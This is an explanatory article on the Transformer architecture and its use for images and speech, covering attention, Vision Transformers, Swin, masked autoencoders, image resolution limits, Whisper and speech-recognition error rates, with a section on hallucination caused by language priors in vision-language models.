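# Transformers for images, speech and other data, and the subtle errors of multimodal models

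## What does a Transformer do, and why is it not limited to text?

The Transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of items by repeatedly mixing information between them. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation. On English-to-German translation, the larger version scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, which was more than two points above any earlier system. It trained for three and a half days on eight graphics processors. The paper ends with a plan to try the design on images, audio and video.

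Others have since carried out that plan. Nearly every large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, is a Transformer, and the same design now handles modalities (kinds of data) other than text, such as images, speech and robot actions. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) presents a single model that accepts text, images, video and audio. Models differ in what they accept and produce. In the comparison in *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), Gemma-4-31B accepts text, images and video but produces only text, while Mamoda2.5 accepts and produces both text and images.

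### Tokens and embeddings

A Transformer works on a sequence of tokens. In text, a token is a word or a piece of one. *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025) gives the example of "dreaming", which splits into "dream" and "ing". Tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, which had about 37,000 entries in the 2017 English–German model.

The model then replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. In the 2017 base model, each list had 512 numbers. Training adjusts these numbers, and according to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), tokens with similar meanings or roles end up with similar lists.

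### Attention

A word like "bank" starts with the same embedding whether it appears next to "river" or "loan". Attention is the operation that adds this context, with each token gathering information from the others, weighted by computed relevance.

From each token's list of numbers (its vector) the model computes three more vectors, using matrices that it learned in training: a query, a key and a value. The usual comparison is with looking something up in a dictionary, where the query is the search term, the keys are the headwords and the values are the entries. A dictionary returns the one entry that matches. Attention matches every entry to some degree and returns a blend. In symbols:

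$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, with one token per row. The product $QK^{\top}$ contains a score for every pair of tokens, found by multiplying one token's query by the other's key, number by number, and adding the results. Each score is then divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1 by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total of the results in that row.

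The sentence "herbivores eat plants" comes from *An Introduction to Transformers* (Turner, 2023). Here, each word is one token, and the query of "eat" is (2, 0, 1, 1). All the numbers are invented for this example. Each key has four numbers, so the divisor is 2.

| Token | Key | Query × key | Divided by 2 | $e$ to that power | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| herbivores | (1, 3, 2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (10, 0) |
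| eat | (0, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (1, 1) |
| plants | (1, 0, −1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (0, 10) |

The result for "eat" is 0.67 × (10, 0) + 0.24 × (1, 1) + 0.09 × (0, 10), or about (6.9, 1.1). Most of it comes from "herbivores". The Transformer does the same calculation for the other two words at the same time.

Vaswani and colleagues divided the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because longer vectors tend to produce larger scores. With very large scores, softmax puts almost all the weight on one token, which they suspected would nearly eliminate the signal that training uses to correct the model.

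The original Transformer also ran eight attention calculations, called heads, side by side. Each head had its own matrices and used shorter vectors of 64 numbers. This lets two tokens be relevant to each other in one respect but not in another. The translation score was 0.9 points lower with a single head and slightly lower with 32.

### Layers, encoder and decoder

Attention only blends information already in the tokens' vectors. A small feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately, using the same learned numbers at every position. Turner describes attention as working across the sequence and the feed-forward network as working across the features of each token. Each stage adds its result to the existing vector instead of replacing it. The two stages together make up a layer, and a Transformer is a stack of layers.

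The 2017 model had two such stacks of six layers each. The encoder, the part of a model that turns an input into embeddings, processed the English sentence, and every English token could draw on every other. The decoder, the part that produces output one token at a time, each conditioned on those before it, generated the German translation. During training, the decoder receives the whole correct translation, so a mask sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity. This makes their weights zero and prevents the model from copying the answer. Each decoder layer also has a second attention step, which takes its queries from the German side and its keys and values from the encoder's output. This lets every German token draw on the entire English sentence.

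Many later models keep only one of the stacks. The GPT models behind ChatGPT are decoders, and BERT, a Google model for analysing text, is an encoder.

### Training

A decoder's last step turns the vector at the current position into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. The probability of a whole text is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, as the book *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) sets out. For the three-word sentence above, that is:

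$$P(\text{herbivores eat plants})=P(\text{herbivores})\times P(\text{eat}\mid\text{herbivores})\times P(\text{plants}\mid\text{herbivores eat})$$

Training adjusts the model's numbers, called parameters, so that real text becomes more probable under this formula. This is called next-token prediction, and it needs no human labelling because the text already contains the correct next token at each position. The mask lets the model make all the predictions for a passage at once.

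Pretraining is the long first phase of training, on a huge, general collection of data. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set. DeepSeek (2026) pretrained the larger of its V4 language models on 33 trillion tokens, then fine-tuned copies of it into specialists, using examples from fields such as mathematics and coding. It improved the specialists with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that meet set criteria, and then trained a single model to imitate them.

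Transformers can learn by predicting the next token or by filling in hidden ones. BERT learned by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides of the gap. *Token Communications* (2025) describes both methods for images, where a model can predict tokens row by row or fill in hidden ones.

### Attention ignores order

If we change the sentence in the table to "plants eat herbivores", the query of "eat" stays the same, and so do the three keys and the three values. Only the order of the rows changes, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. "Eat" therefore gets (6.9, 1.1) again, although the sentence now means something quite different.

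*Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) proves that, for any input, attention without position information is permutation-equivariant, meaning that shuffling the input tokens only shuffles the outputs in the same way. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) extends the proof layer by layer to the whole Transformer stack.

The remedy is to mark each token with its position. Vaswani and colleagues added a vector of sine and cosine values to each embedding, with different values for each position. They also tried position vectors that the model learned, and the translations were almost as good.

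Decoders, however, get some information about order from the mask itself, because the first token can draw only on itself, the second on two tokens, and so on. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained models with no position vectors. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. A two-way model of the BERT type had a perplexity of 147 without position vectors and about 4 with them. For a decoder with 1.3 billion parameters, the figures were 13.10 without and 13.05 with. The decoder without position vectors was still using order, since its average error rose from about 4 to about 11 when the researchers shuffled the preceding words.

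How a decoder works out position is less settled. Haviv and colleagues conjecture that it effectively counts the tokens preceding each token, while *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) points to similarities between the vectors of nearby tokens. Either way, the claim that attention ignores order is strictly true only of unmasked attention.

### Nor does it depend on the kind of data

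The formula also contains nothing specific to words. Its inputs and outputs are vectors, and the input vectors can be computed from a small square of a photograph or a short slice of a recording as well as from a word like "herbivores". The formula does not distinguish between kinds of data, so when one sequence contains several, the input has to indicate which is which. *Perceiver* (2021), a design for images, sound and video, attaches numbers to each input element that mark its position and modality.

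Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) tested this generality in *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*, using GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had trained on text alone. They froze its attention and feed-forward layers, then trained the rest, less than 0.1% of the parameters, to classify images, protein sequences and strings of bits. The trained parts were a new input layer, a new output layer, the position vectors and some scaling factors. Information could therefore pass between pieces of an image only through attention layers trained on text.

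The frozen model recognised 98.0% of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, it classified 72.1% correctly, against 70.3% for a Transformer trained on the photographs from scratch. The CIFAR-10 comparison is weaker than it looks because the frozen model had 36 layers and the one trained from scratch had three. Deeper models were hard to train from scratch on so little data.

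The control with random numbers is more telling, I think it's fair to say, than the headline result.

A frozen twelve-layer model pretrained on text scored 68.2% on the photographs, while one with random, untrained layers scored 61.7%. The random model's 91.7% on the digits is no better than what a simple linear classifier gets from the raw pixels. Compared with pretraining on text, pretraining on images raised the score on the photographs to 72.5% but lowered the score on the proteins from 12.7% to 7.5%. What attention layers learn from text therefore partly carries over to other data, though pretraining on the same kind of data can work better.

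A Transformer can therefore work on any data, given a way to cut it into tokens, a way to mark their position and a training objective. The survey *Multimodal Learning with Transformers* (2022) lists dozens of ways to cut sound, text, images and video into tokens. The design is this general because it assumes very little about the data, so a Transformer has to learn from examples that, for instance, neighbouring pixels belong together. Convolutional networks, the older standard for images, have that assumption built in.

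### The cost of comparing everything with everything

Attention computes a score for every pair of tokens, so a thousand tokens need a million scores and two thousand need four million. Each score takes about $d$ multiplications, where $d$ is the length of the vectors, so the work grows as $n^2 \cdot d$ for $n$ tokens. This was manageable in "Attention Is All You Need" because the number of tokens in a sentence is usually smaller than $d$.

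The number of attention scores for an image or a recording depends on how finely it is cut into tokens. A CIFAR-10 photograph measures 32 by 32 pixels. Cut into squares of 4 by 4 pixels, as in the GPT-2 experiment, it makes 64 tokens and 4,096 scores. Fed in one pixel at a time, it makes 1,024 tokens and over a million scores, 256 times as many. Larger pieces therefore reduce computation, but they leave fine detail to be represented by the numbers inside a single token.

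*On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (2022) proves that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no method can avoid quadratic growth in computation and stay highly accurate on every input. Approximations may still do well on ordinary data, because the proofs concern worst cases. DeepSeek compresses the stored keys and values and, in some layers, attends only to a selection of them. With a million tokens of context, its larger V4 model needs 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor.

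### What a decoder expects

A decoder trained to continue text learns which words usually follow others. After "herbivores eat", it gives "plants" a high probability without needing an image. Engineers can connect this decoder to images to make a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. The new model still has the patterns the decoder learned from text.

The language prior is what the model expects the text to say before it takes the image or sound into account. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) turns it into a number. Give the text alone, $x_l$, to a language model, and compare the probability of its favourite completion $\hat{w}$ with that of the correct one, $w^{\text{gold}}$:

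$$p_{\text{ling}}=\frac{P(\hat{w}\mid x_l)}{P(\hat{w}\mid x_l)+P(w^{\text{gold}}\mid x_l)}$$

Suppose the photograph shows an unripe banana and the text begins "The banana is". If the text-only model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.60 and "green" 0.10, the score is 0.60/0.70, or 0.86. The text alone favors "yellow" by six to one, and the evidence from the image has to outweigh that. *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* (2025) uses the term slightly differently, to mean the model's reliance on such patterns rather than the expectation itself. The expectation is often useful because it lets a model make out a smudged word from the rest of the sentence.

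A hallucination is output that states something the input does not support, such as calling the green, unripe banana "yellow". Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues studied captions that mention objects absent from the picture in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018). They found that models which hallucinated more also tended to make more errors driven by language priors. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) separates captions that contradict the image from captions that can't be checked against it.

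An answer is grounded if it depends on the image or sound the model was given. An ungrounded answer can still be correct. For example, a model that answers "yellow" whatever the photograph shows will be right about the color of most bananas.

These errors can be very small. *Let there be a clock on the beach* (2021) shows captions in which a model wrote "dog" for a horse or "skateboard" for a traffic light, but otherwise kept the sentence much the same. Or suppose a vision-language model is asked to type out a photographed, handwritten cake recipe. It gets the ingredients and the order of the steps right and improves the spelling, but it changes a tablespoon of baking powder to a teaspoon. Most recipes use a teaspoon, so the wrong line reads more naturally than the right one, and only someone who checks the card will find the mistake.

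## How does a Transformer read an image?

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for its red, green and blue. A Transformer works on a sequence of vectors, so the first step is to turn the grid into such a sequence. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) set out a method that many later models follow. Its Vision Transformer, or ViT, is an encoder much like the one in the 2017 translation model. It has no mask, so every piece of the image can use information from every other piece.

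### From pixels to tokens

ViT cuts a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, called patches. That makes 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches, and each patch contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers.

ViT then multiplies those 768 numbers by a learned matrix, the same one for every patch, to get the patch's embedding. Each column of the matrix measures one pattern. For a simplified patch of four grey pixels, with brightness 0.9 and 0.9 in the top row and 0.1 and 0.1 in the bottom row, a column containing (1, 1, −1, −1) gives 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.6. This column measures how much brighter the top is than the bottom, so an evenly grey patch gives 0. In the smallest ViT, called Base, the matrix has 768 columns, so the embedding also has 768 numbers. In the Large version, it has 1,024.

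Because attention ignores order, ViT adds a learned position vector to each embedding. It also puts a class token at the front of the sequence, an extra learned vector that does not come from any part of the image. In symbols, the input to the first layer is:

$$z_0=[x_{\text{class}};\;x^1E;\;x^2E;\;\dots;\;x^NE]+E_{\text{pos}}$$

Here $x^1$ to $x^N$ are the $N = 196$ patches, $E$ is the learned matrix, $x_{\text{class}}$ is the class token and $E_{\text{pos}}$ holds the 197 position vectors. The semicolons mean that the vectors are stacked as rows. After the last layer, a classifier uses only the class token's vector to choose a category, such as "beagle", so attention has to move the information needed for that choice from the patches into that vector.

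The position vectors number the patches in reading order. Before training, they don't indicate that patch 15 lies directly below patch 1. After training, patches that were close together had similar position vectors, and the pattern showed the rows and columns of the grid. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also trained a model without position vectors. On a quick test that fits a simple classifier to five photographs per category, it scored 61.4%, compared with 64.2% for the model with them. A version with separate vectors for row and column did no better, at 64.0%. The researchers describe the gap between having position information and having none as large, but say the way of encoding it made little or no difference. They suspect that a 14 by 14 grid of patches is small enough for a model to learn its layout easily under any of the schemes they tried.

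### What a larger image costs

Doubling the side of the image to 448 pixels gives 28 rows of 28, or 784 patches, which is four times as many. Attention compares every patch with every other, so the number of pairs goes from 196² = 38,416 to 784² = 614,656, or 16 times as many. (The class token adds one to each count and barely changes the ratio.)

The running time grows more slowly than that at first. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Swin Transformer*, give the number of multiplications in one attention stage, leaving out softmax, as

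$$4nC^2+2n^2C$$

for $n$ patches and vectors of length $C$. The first term covers the matrices that produce queries, keys, values and the final output, and the second covers the comparing and blending of tokens. For ViT-Base at 224 pixels, the first comes to 462 million and the second to only 59 million. The two are equal when $n=2C$, which for ViT-Base means 1,536 patches, or an image about 630 pixels wide.

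Measured speeds fit this. Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020), in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, ran a model of the same shape on images of different sizes. Going from 224 to 384 pixels multiplied the number of patches by 2.9 and the number of pairs by 8.6, but speed fell by a factor of only 3.4, from 291 images a second to 86. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, rose from 81.8% to 83.1%.

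### What convolutional networks have built in

A convolutional network slides a small grid of learned numbers, often 3 by 3, across the image and computes a result at each position. Each result depends only on neighbouring pixels, a property called locality. The numbers in the grid are the same at every position, so if a cat moves ten pixels to the right, the network's response to it moves ten pixels to the right. This property, called translation equivariance, lets a network that has learned to detect whiskers in one corner of a picture detect them in the others without more examples.

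ViT has very little built-in ability to recognize an object that has moved within the image. If a cat moves by 16 pixels, the width of one patch, the same patch contents appear with different position vectors. If it moves by 8 pixels, the contents of the patches themselves change. Nothing in the design makes the model treat these as the same cat, so it has to learn that from examples.

A Transformer does seem to learn some of the local processing that is built into a convolutional network. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image each attention head gathered information. In the lowest layers, some heads drew on most of the image, while others drew mainly on nearby patches. This local attention was less pronounced when a convolutional network processed the image first, which suggests that the local heads do a similar job to early convolutions.

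### How much data replaces the assumptions?

Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained each ViT model on one of three sets of labelled photographs: ImageNet, the larger ImageNet-21k, which contains ImageNet, and JFT-300M, a private Google collection. They then fine-tuned every model on ImageNet at a resolution of 384 pixels. The table shows the percentage of ImageNet test photographs that each model classified correctly.

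| Pretraining data | Photographs | Base (86 million parameters) | Large (307 million) | Huge (632 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 77.9 | 76.5 | not tested |
| ImageNet-21k | 14 million | 84.0 | 85.2 | 85.1 |
| JFT-300M | 303 million | 84.2 | 87.1 | 88.0 |

Base and Large use 16-pixel patches, and Huge uses 14-pixel ones. When pretrained on ImageNet alone, Large did worse than Base, and ResNet-type convolutional networks did better than both. Pretraining on JFT-300M raised Large's accuracy by more than ten points over its ImageNet result. Base gained almost nothing from JFT-300M beyond what it had gained from ImageNet-21k, so a model has to be large enough to benefit from the extra photographs.

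The three collections differ in their categories as well as their size, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size. A second experiment varied only the number of photographs, using random subsets of JFT-300M. A version of Base with 32-pixel patches did much worse than a ResNet of similar speed when both trained on 9 million photographs, but better when they trained on 90 million or more.

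ViT also took less computation to train than ResNets, though its advantage was smaller in controlled comparisons. In the main comparison, Large reached 87.8% after 680 core-days on Google's TPU chips, while the best ResNet, pretrained on the same collection, reached 87.5% after 9,900. The ResNet used nearly 15 times as many core-days, but the two had different training schedules. In a controlled comparison, Large reached 87.1% with 1,567 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ calculations), and a ResNet needed 3,306 to reach 87.2%. Across several such comparisons, ViT needed between a quarter and a half of the computation.

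Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias", the assumptions built into a model's design. Their results on JFT-300M support this, but their poor results on ImageNet turned out to depend heavily on how they had trained the model.

### Training on less data

Touvron and colleagues trained ViT-Base on ImageNet alone, without changing its design. Their version, DeiT, scored 83.1% at 384 pixels, compared with 77.9% for the original. Training took under three days on one computer with eight graphics processors.

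The fix was mostly data augmentation, which alters the training photographs so that the model rarely gets the same one twice. Some methods distort the colours or blank out a rectangle, and others blend two photographs and their labels. Switching off some of these methods lowered accuracy at 224 pixels from 81.8% to as low as 75.8%. The recipe was also sensitive to changes. Two runs without parts of the regularisation (steps that discourage a model from memorising its training data) ended at around 4% accuracy, possibly because other settings needed to change too.

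Touvron and colleagues then trained DeiT to imitate a convolutional network as well as to match the labels. They added a second special token, the distillation token, and trained its output to match the convolutional network's prediction. This raised the score to 84.5%, and longer training raised it to 85.2%. The same-sized ViT had reached 84.2% using the 303 million photographs in JFT-300M.

The student became more accurate with a convolutional teacher than with a similarly accurate Transformer teacher. At 224 pixels, a Transformer teacher with 81.8% accuracy produced a student with 81.9%, while a convolutional teacher with 81.7% produced one with 82.7%. Touvron and colleagues think the student probably picked up some of the convolutional network's assumptions from its answers. If so, locality and translation equivariance are useful to a Transformer, but it can learn them in training instead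 of having them built into its design.

DeiT's training also became unstable beyond 18 layers. *Going deeper with Image Transformers* (Touvron, Cord and colleagues, 2021) addressed this by multiplying the output of each stage by learned factors that start close to zero. Each layer therefore changes its input very little at first, and its influence grows as the factors do. A small model's accuracy rose from 80.5% with 12 layers to 82.9% with 36. The largest model, which also introduced the class token only in its last few layers, reached 86.5% using only photographs from ImageNet.

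### Attention within windows

Classification needs one answer per image, but other tasks need an answer for each object or even each pixel. ViT's grid of 16-pixel patches is coarse for these tasks, and making the patches smaller quickly increases the computation needed. The Swin Transformer, from Liu and colleagues, starts with patches of 4 by 4 pixels and limits attention to windows of 7 by 7 patches.

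A 224-pixel-square image has 56 rows of 56 patches, each four pixels wide, for a total of 3,136. Full attention would compare 9.8 million pairs of patches. If the image is divided into 64 windows of 49 patches, and patches are compared only within their own window, there are 64 × 49², or about 154,000 pairs, which is 64 times fewer. Doubling the side of the image then multiplies the pairs by four instead of 16, because there are four times as many windows of the same size.

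If the windows stayed fixed, information could not cross their borders, so Swin shifts them by three patches down and across in every second layer. Patches on either side of an old border then fall into the same window. The shift raised accuracy on ImageNet from 80.2% to 81.3%, and the score on COCO, a set of photographs used to test object detection, from 47.7 to 50.5. Detection probably gained more because objects often straddle a border.

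Swin also merges each block of 2 by 2 neighbouring tokens into one at three points in the network. This shrinks the grid from 56 by 56 to 7 by 7, so early layers handle fine detail and late ones handle large shapes, much as in a convolutional network. The small and tiny versions of Swin beat a DeiT that used similar compute by 1.5 points on ImageNet and by 5.3 on ADE20K, a test of labelling every pixel. Adding a fixed position vector for each patch improved Swin's classification by 0.4 points but slightly harmed detection and pixel labelling. Liu and colleagues take these results as a reason to keep some translation invariance in the design, and their case is strongest for the two tasks that the position vectors harmed.

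### Learning without labels

Every photograph in JFT-300M had labels, which are expensive to produce. Language models don't need labels because they learn by predicting missing text, and *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) showed that a version of this method works for images.

A masked autoencoder hides 75% of an image's patches at random during training. The encoder processes only the remaining patches, usually 49 of 196. A small decoder then receives the encoder's 49 outputs plus a placeholder for each hidden patch, and predicts the missing pixels. Training penalises the squared difference between the predicted and true pixel values in the hidden patches. Afterwards, researchers discard the decoder and keep the encoder.

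Neighbouring patches resemble each other so closely that a model could fill small gaps by extending lines and textures. Hiding most of the image, rather than the 15% of words that BERT typically hides, forces the model to use larger structure. Keeping the placeholders out of the encoder also made training about three times faster. With this pretraining, ViT-Large's ImageNet accuracy rose to 84.9%, from 82.5% when trained from scratch. ViT-Huge reached 87.8%, close to the 88.0% in the table above for pretraining on JFT-300M.

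The filled-in patches often differed from the original photograph but still looked plausible. This does no harm in pretraining, since only the encoder is kept afterward, though it is an early example, involving only images, of a network filling a gap with likely but incorrect content.

DINO models also learn without labels, but they do so by comparing different views of one photograph. A student network and a teacher network receive large and small crops of it. *How to Build Robust, Scalable Models for GSV-Based Indicators in Neighborhood Research* (2026) describes the aim as matching local crops to global ones. For example, the student might get a dog's ear while the teacher gets most of the dog. Training pushes the student's output towards the teacher's. The teacher's parameters are a running average of the student's and are not trained directly.

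In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) scaled this up to 7 billion parameters. The training set contained 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts, according to *UltraBench 2* (2026). At this scale, the vectors for individual patches became less useful as training went on, because summarising the whole image can conflict with describing each part of it.

The repair, Gram anchoring, preserves the similarities between patches. For each image, it computes the dot product of every pair of patch vectors, which gives a table with one row and one column per patch. It then penalises the student if this table differs from the one produced by an earlier, better version of the teacher. The vectors can still change, as long as patches that were alike stay alike.

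Systems that used DINOv3 as a frozen encoder scored 66.1 on COCO object detection and 63.0 on ADE20K. Swin's best scores in 2021 were 58.7 and 53.5, although the other parts of the detection and labelling systems had also changed since then. On tasks that concern the whole image, DINOv3 only matched encoders trained on captioned images. Many vision-language models use caption-trained encoders. Two recent encoders of this kind, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, were each trained on more than 40 billion image-text pairs.

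### How shrinking an image loses detail

Many widely used encoders first resize every image to fixed dimensions. The *LongCat-Flash-Omni Technical Report* (2025) warns that this can lose a lot of information, particularly from very large images and from long, narrow ones.

Shrinking a scanned page to fit an image encoder can make its text unreadable. An A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch measures 2,480 by 3,508 pixels. Ten-point type is 10/72 of an inch high, or about 42 pixels in the scan. If the encoder accepts at most 336 pixels on the long side, the page shrinks by a factor of 10.4 and the type is left about 4 pixels high. In a printed recipe, "tbsp" and "tsp" become grey marks roughly 8 and 6 pixels wide. With 14-pixel patches, each token covers a square of paper about 12 millimetres across, which can contain parts of three lines of text.

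All this happens before the first layer of the Transformer. If the letter shapes are lost by then, no later layer can recover them, and the decoder must predict the text from only the blurred marks and its language prior.

### Tiles and native resolution

One remedy is to cut the large image into tiles and encode each one separately. Tiles of 384 by 384 pixels would cover the A4 scan in 7 columns and 10 rows, with the type still 42 pixels high. Each tile has 576 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so the page has 40,320. Attention within the tiles compares 23 million pairs of patches, whereas attention across the whole page would compare 1.6 billion. But the encoder cannot pass information from one tile to the next. A border may cut through a word or separate a number from its row heading, and the language model has to put the pieces back together. Some systems add a small copy of the whole image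 to help with this.

The other remedy is native resolution, where the encoder accepts images of different sizes and shapes and the number of patches varies accordingly. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a general shift towards it. The main difficulty is position vectors, because an encoder trained on a 14 by 14 grid has none for a 24 by 24 one. ViT dealt with this by interpolation, stretching the grid of learned vectors and calculating the new ones from their neighbours. Keye-VL does the same, and it packs images of different sizes into one training batch to avoid wasting computation on padding. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) also uses a native-resolution encoder, while LongCat's encoder begins training at a low fixed resolution, such as 224 pixels, and moves to native resolution later.

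Models that read images at "native" resolution usually still limit image size. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a model for personal devices that resizes each image once, keeping its proportions. It cuts the image into 14-pixel patches and, after the encoder, merges each 2 by 2 block of patches into one token. A 448 by 448 pixel image makes 1,024 patches, which become 256 tokens for the language model. The limit is 4,096 tokens per image. The full A4 scan would need about 11,100, so it has to shrink to around 1,480 by 2,130 pixels. Ten-point type is then about 25 pixels high, six times its height in the 336-pixel version.

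Aneja, Harrison and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in the *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report*. They trained a smaller, 5-billion-parameter test model on 10 million image-text pairs, mostly screenshots and other computer-use data, and changed only how it handled images. ScreenSpot tests whether a model can locate a described button or field on a screen, and ScreenSpot-Pro uses much denser, higher-resolution screens. V*Bench tests whether a model can answer questions about small details in large photographs.

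| Method | Most tokens per image | ScreenSpot | ScreenSpot-Pro | V*Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiles | 3,096 | 67.8 | 5.4 | 51.8 |
| Tiles, combining several scales | 2,048 | 79.1 | 10.6 | 57.1 |
| Native resolution | 2,048 | 81.5 | 9.2 | 51.3 |
| Native resolution | 3,600 | 79.7 | 17.5 | 56.0 |

At native resolution, raising the token limit from 2,048 to 3,600 nearly doubled the score on ScreenSpot-Pro. With 16-pixel patches, 3,600 tokens are exactly enough for a 1,280 by 720 screen. The same change slightly lowered the score on the easier ScreenSpot, so extra tokens seem to help mainly when the detail is small. Plain tiling scored lowest on both screen tests, but tiling at several scales scored highest on V*Bench, with fewer tokens than the larger native version. The encoder also matters. *OneVision-Encoder* (2026) reports a new one that beat SigLIP 2 across 16 tests of images, documents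 and video with the same number of tokens.

More tokens require more time and memory in both the encoder and the language model. At Muse Glimmer's limit, the encoder handles 16,384 patches, and full attention would compare 268 million pairs in every head of every layer. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) describes an encoder that restricts attention to local windows, the same basic idea as in Swin. To reduce the number of tokens, the model also keeps images at the resolution used in training, although its encoder could take larger ones. According to the paper, other models often use more than 16,000 or even 82,000 tokens for one input.

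Some of that computation is wasted, because none of the methods that Aneja and colleagues tested uses the user's question when encoding the image. If someone asks for the number on a distant bus, the empty sky above it gets as many tokens per square centimetre as the bus. Aneja and colleagues suggest encoding the background more coarsely when the question concerns one detail, but the best way to do this is still an open problem.

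## How does a Transformer read speech?

A microphone measures changes in air pressure, and a digital recording stores the measurements as a long list of numbers. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduced Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, which works with 16,000 measurements per second. Thirty seconds of sound gives 480,000 numbers. Attention over all of them would need 230 billion scores, and one measurement carries almost no information about which word someone is saying, so a recogniser has to condense the recording first, much as ViT groups pixels into patches.

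### From air pressure to 1,500 positions

Whisper goes through the recording in windows of 25 milliseconds, or 400 measurements, and calculates how strong each frequency is in each window. A steady hum of 200 cycles a second, for example, completes five cycles in one window and produces a peak at 200 hertz. Whisper then moves the window forward by 10 milliseconds and repeats the calculation. Neighbouring windows overlap by 15 milliseconds, so a short sound at the edge of one window falls nearer the middle of another.

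Whisper then groups the frequencies into 80 bands on the mel scale, which roughly follows how people judge pitch. The bands are narrow for low sounds and wide for high ones, because people can easily tell 200 hertz from 300 but have much more trouble telling 5,000 from 5,100. Taking the logarithm of each band's strength keeps loud sounds from obscuring quiet ones. The result is a log-mel spectrogram, a grid with time along one side and pitch along the other. Every 10-millisecond step adds one frame, a column of 80 numbers.

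Thirty seconds of audio make 3,000 frames. Two small convolutional layers combine three neighbouring frames at a time. The second layer moves forward two frames at each step (a stride of two), so the 3,000 frames become 1,500 positions of 20 milliseconds each. This cuts the number of attention scores from 9 million to 2.25 million. Whisper then adds sine and cosine position vectors, as the 2017 translation model did, and passes the resulting 1,500 vectors to its encoder.

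### Matching sound to text

Speech has no gaps between letters and often none between words, and the same syllable can last twice as long in one sentence as in another. A training example is usually a recording and its transcript, without labels showing which frames belong to which letter. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (Tabrej, Deb and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to handle these missing labels.

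Connectionist temporal classification, or CTC, predicts a letter or a blank at every position, then merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks. The sequence "e, e, g, blank, g" becomes "egg", while "e, e, g, g" becomes "eg". Training adds up the probabilities of all sequences that reduce to the correct text. CTC is fast because it makes all its predictions at once, but no prediction depends on the letters chosen at other positions. It therefore learns little about which words usually go together, so engineers often pair it with a separate language model.

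An encoder-decoder model such as Whisper writes the transcript one token at a time, and each token depends on the whole recording and on the text so far. This is slower, but the decoder learns the patterns of the language along with the sounds. A transducer combines features of both methods. It goes through the recording in order, and a small network keeps track of the text already written. The transducer can start writing before the recording ends, so it suits live captions.

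### Counting the errors

Researchers usually compare recognisers by word error rate. They line up the output with a correct transcript and count the substituted, deleted and inserted words:

$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of words in the correct transcript. Suppose a doctor dictates "please give her the hydralazine before lunch today", which has eight words. If a recogniser leaves out "the", that is one deletion, and the word error rate is 1/8, or 12.5%. If it keeps "the" but writes "hydroxyzine" for "hydralazine", that is one substitution, and the rate is still 12.5%. The missing "the" is harmless, but the substitution replaces a drug for high blood pressure with an antihistamine.

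Word error rate also penalises differences that aren't errors, such as "you are" for "you're" or "$68 million" for "sixty-eight million dollars". Radford and colleagues standardised both texts before comparing them, which lowered the word error rate by up to half on several test sets. They had developed their rules while inspecting Whisper's output, so they checked them against rules developed independently. The two sets of rules gave similar results on most test sets, but Radford and colleagues' rules favoured Whisper on three. Small differences between published scores can come from the choice of such rules.

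### Adding convolution back

A Transformer has to learn from examples that neighbouring frames belong together, just as it does with neighbouring pixels. Gulati, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Conformer*, put that assumption back into the encoder by adding a convolution to each layer. Attention connects distant parts of a recording, and convolution picks up local patterns, such as the short burst of a "t" followed by a vowel. For an input $x$, one layer calculates:

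$$\begin{aligned}
a&=x+\tfrac12\,\text{FFN}(x)\\
b&=a+\text{Attention}(a)\\
c&=b+\text{Conv}(b)\\
y&=\text{Norm}\left(c+\tfrac12\,\text{FFN}(c)\right)
\end{aligned}$$

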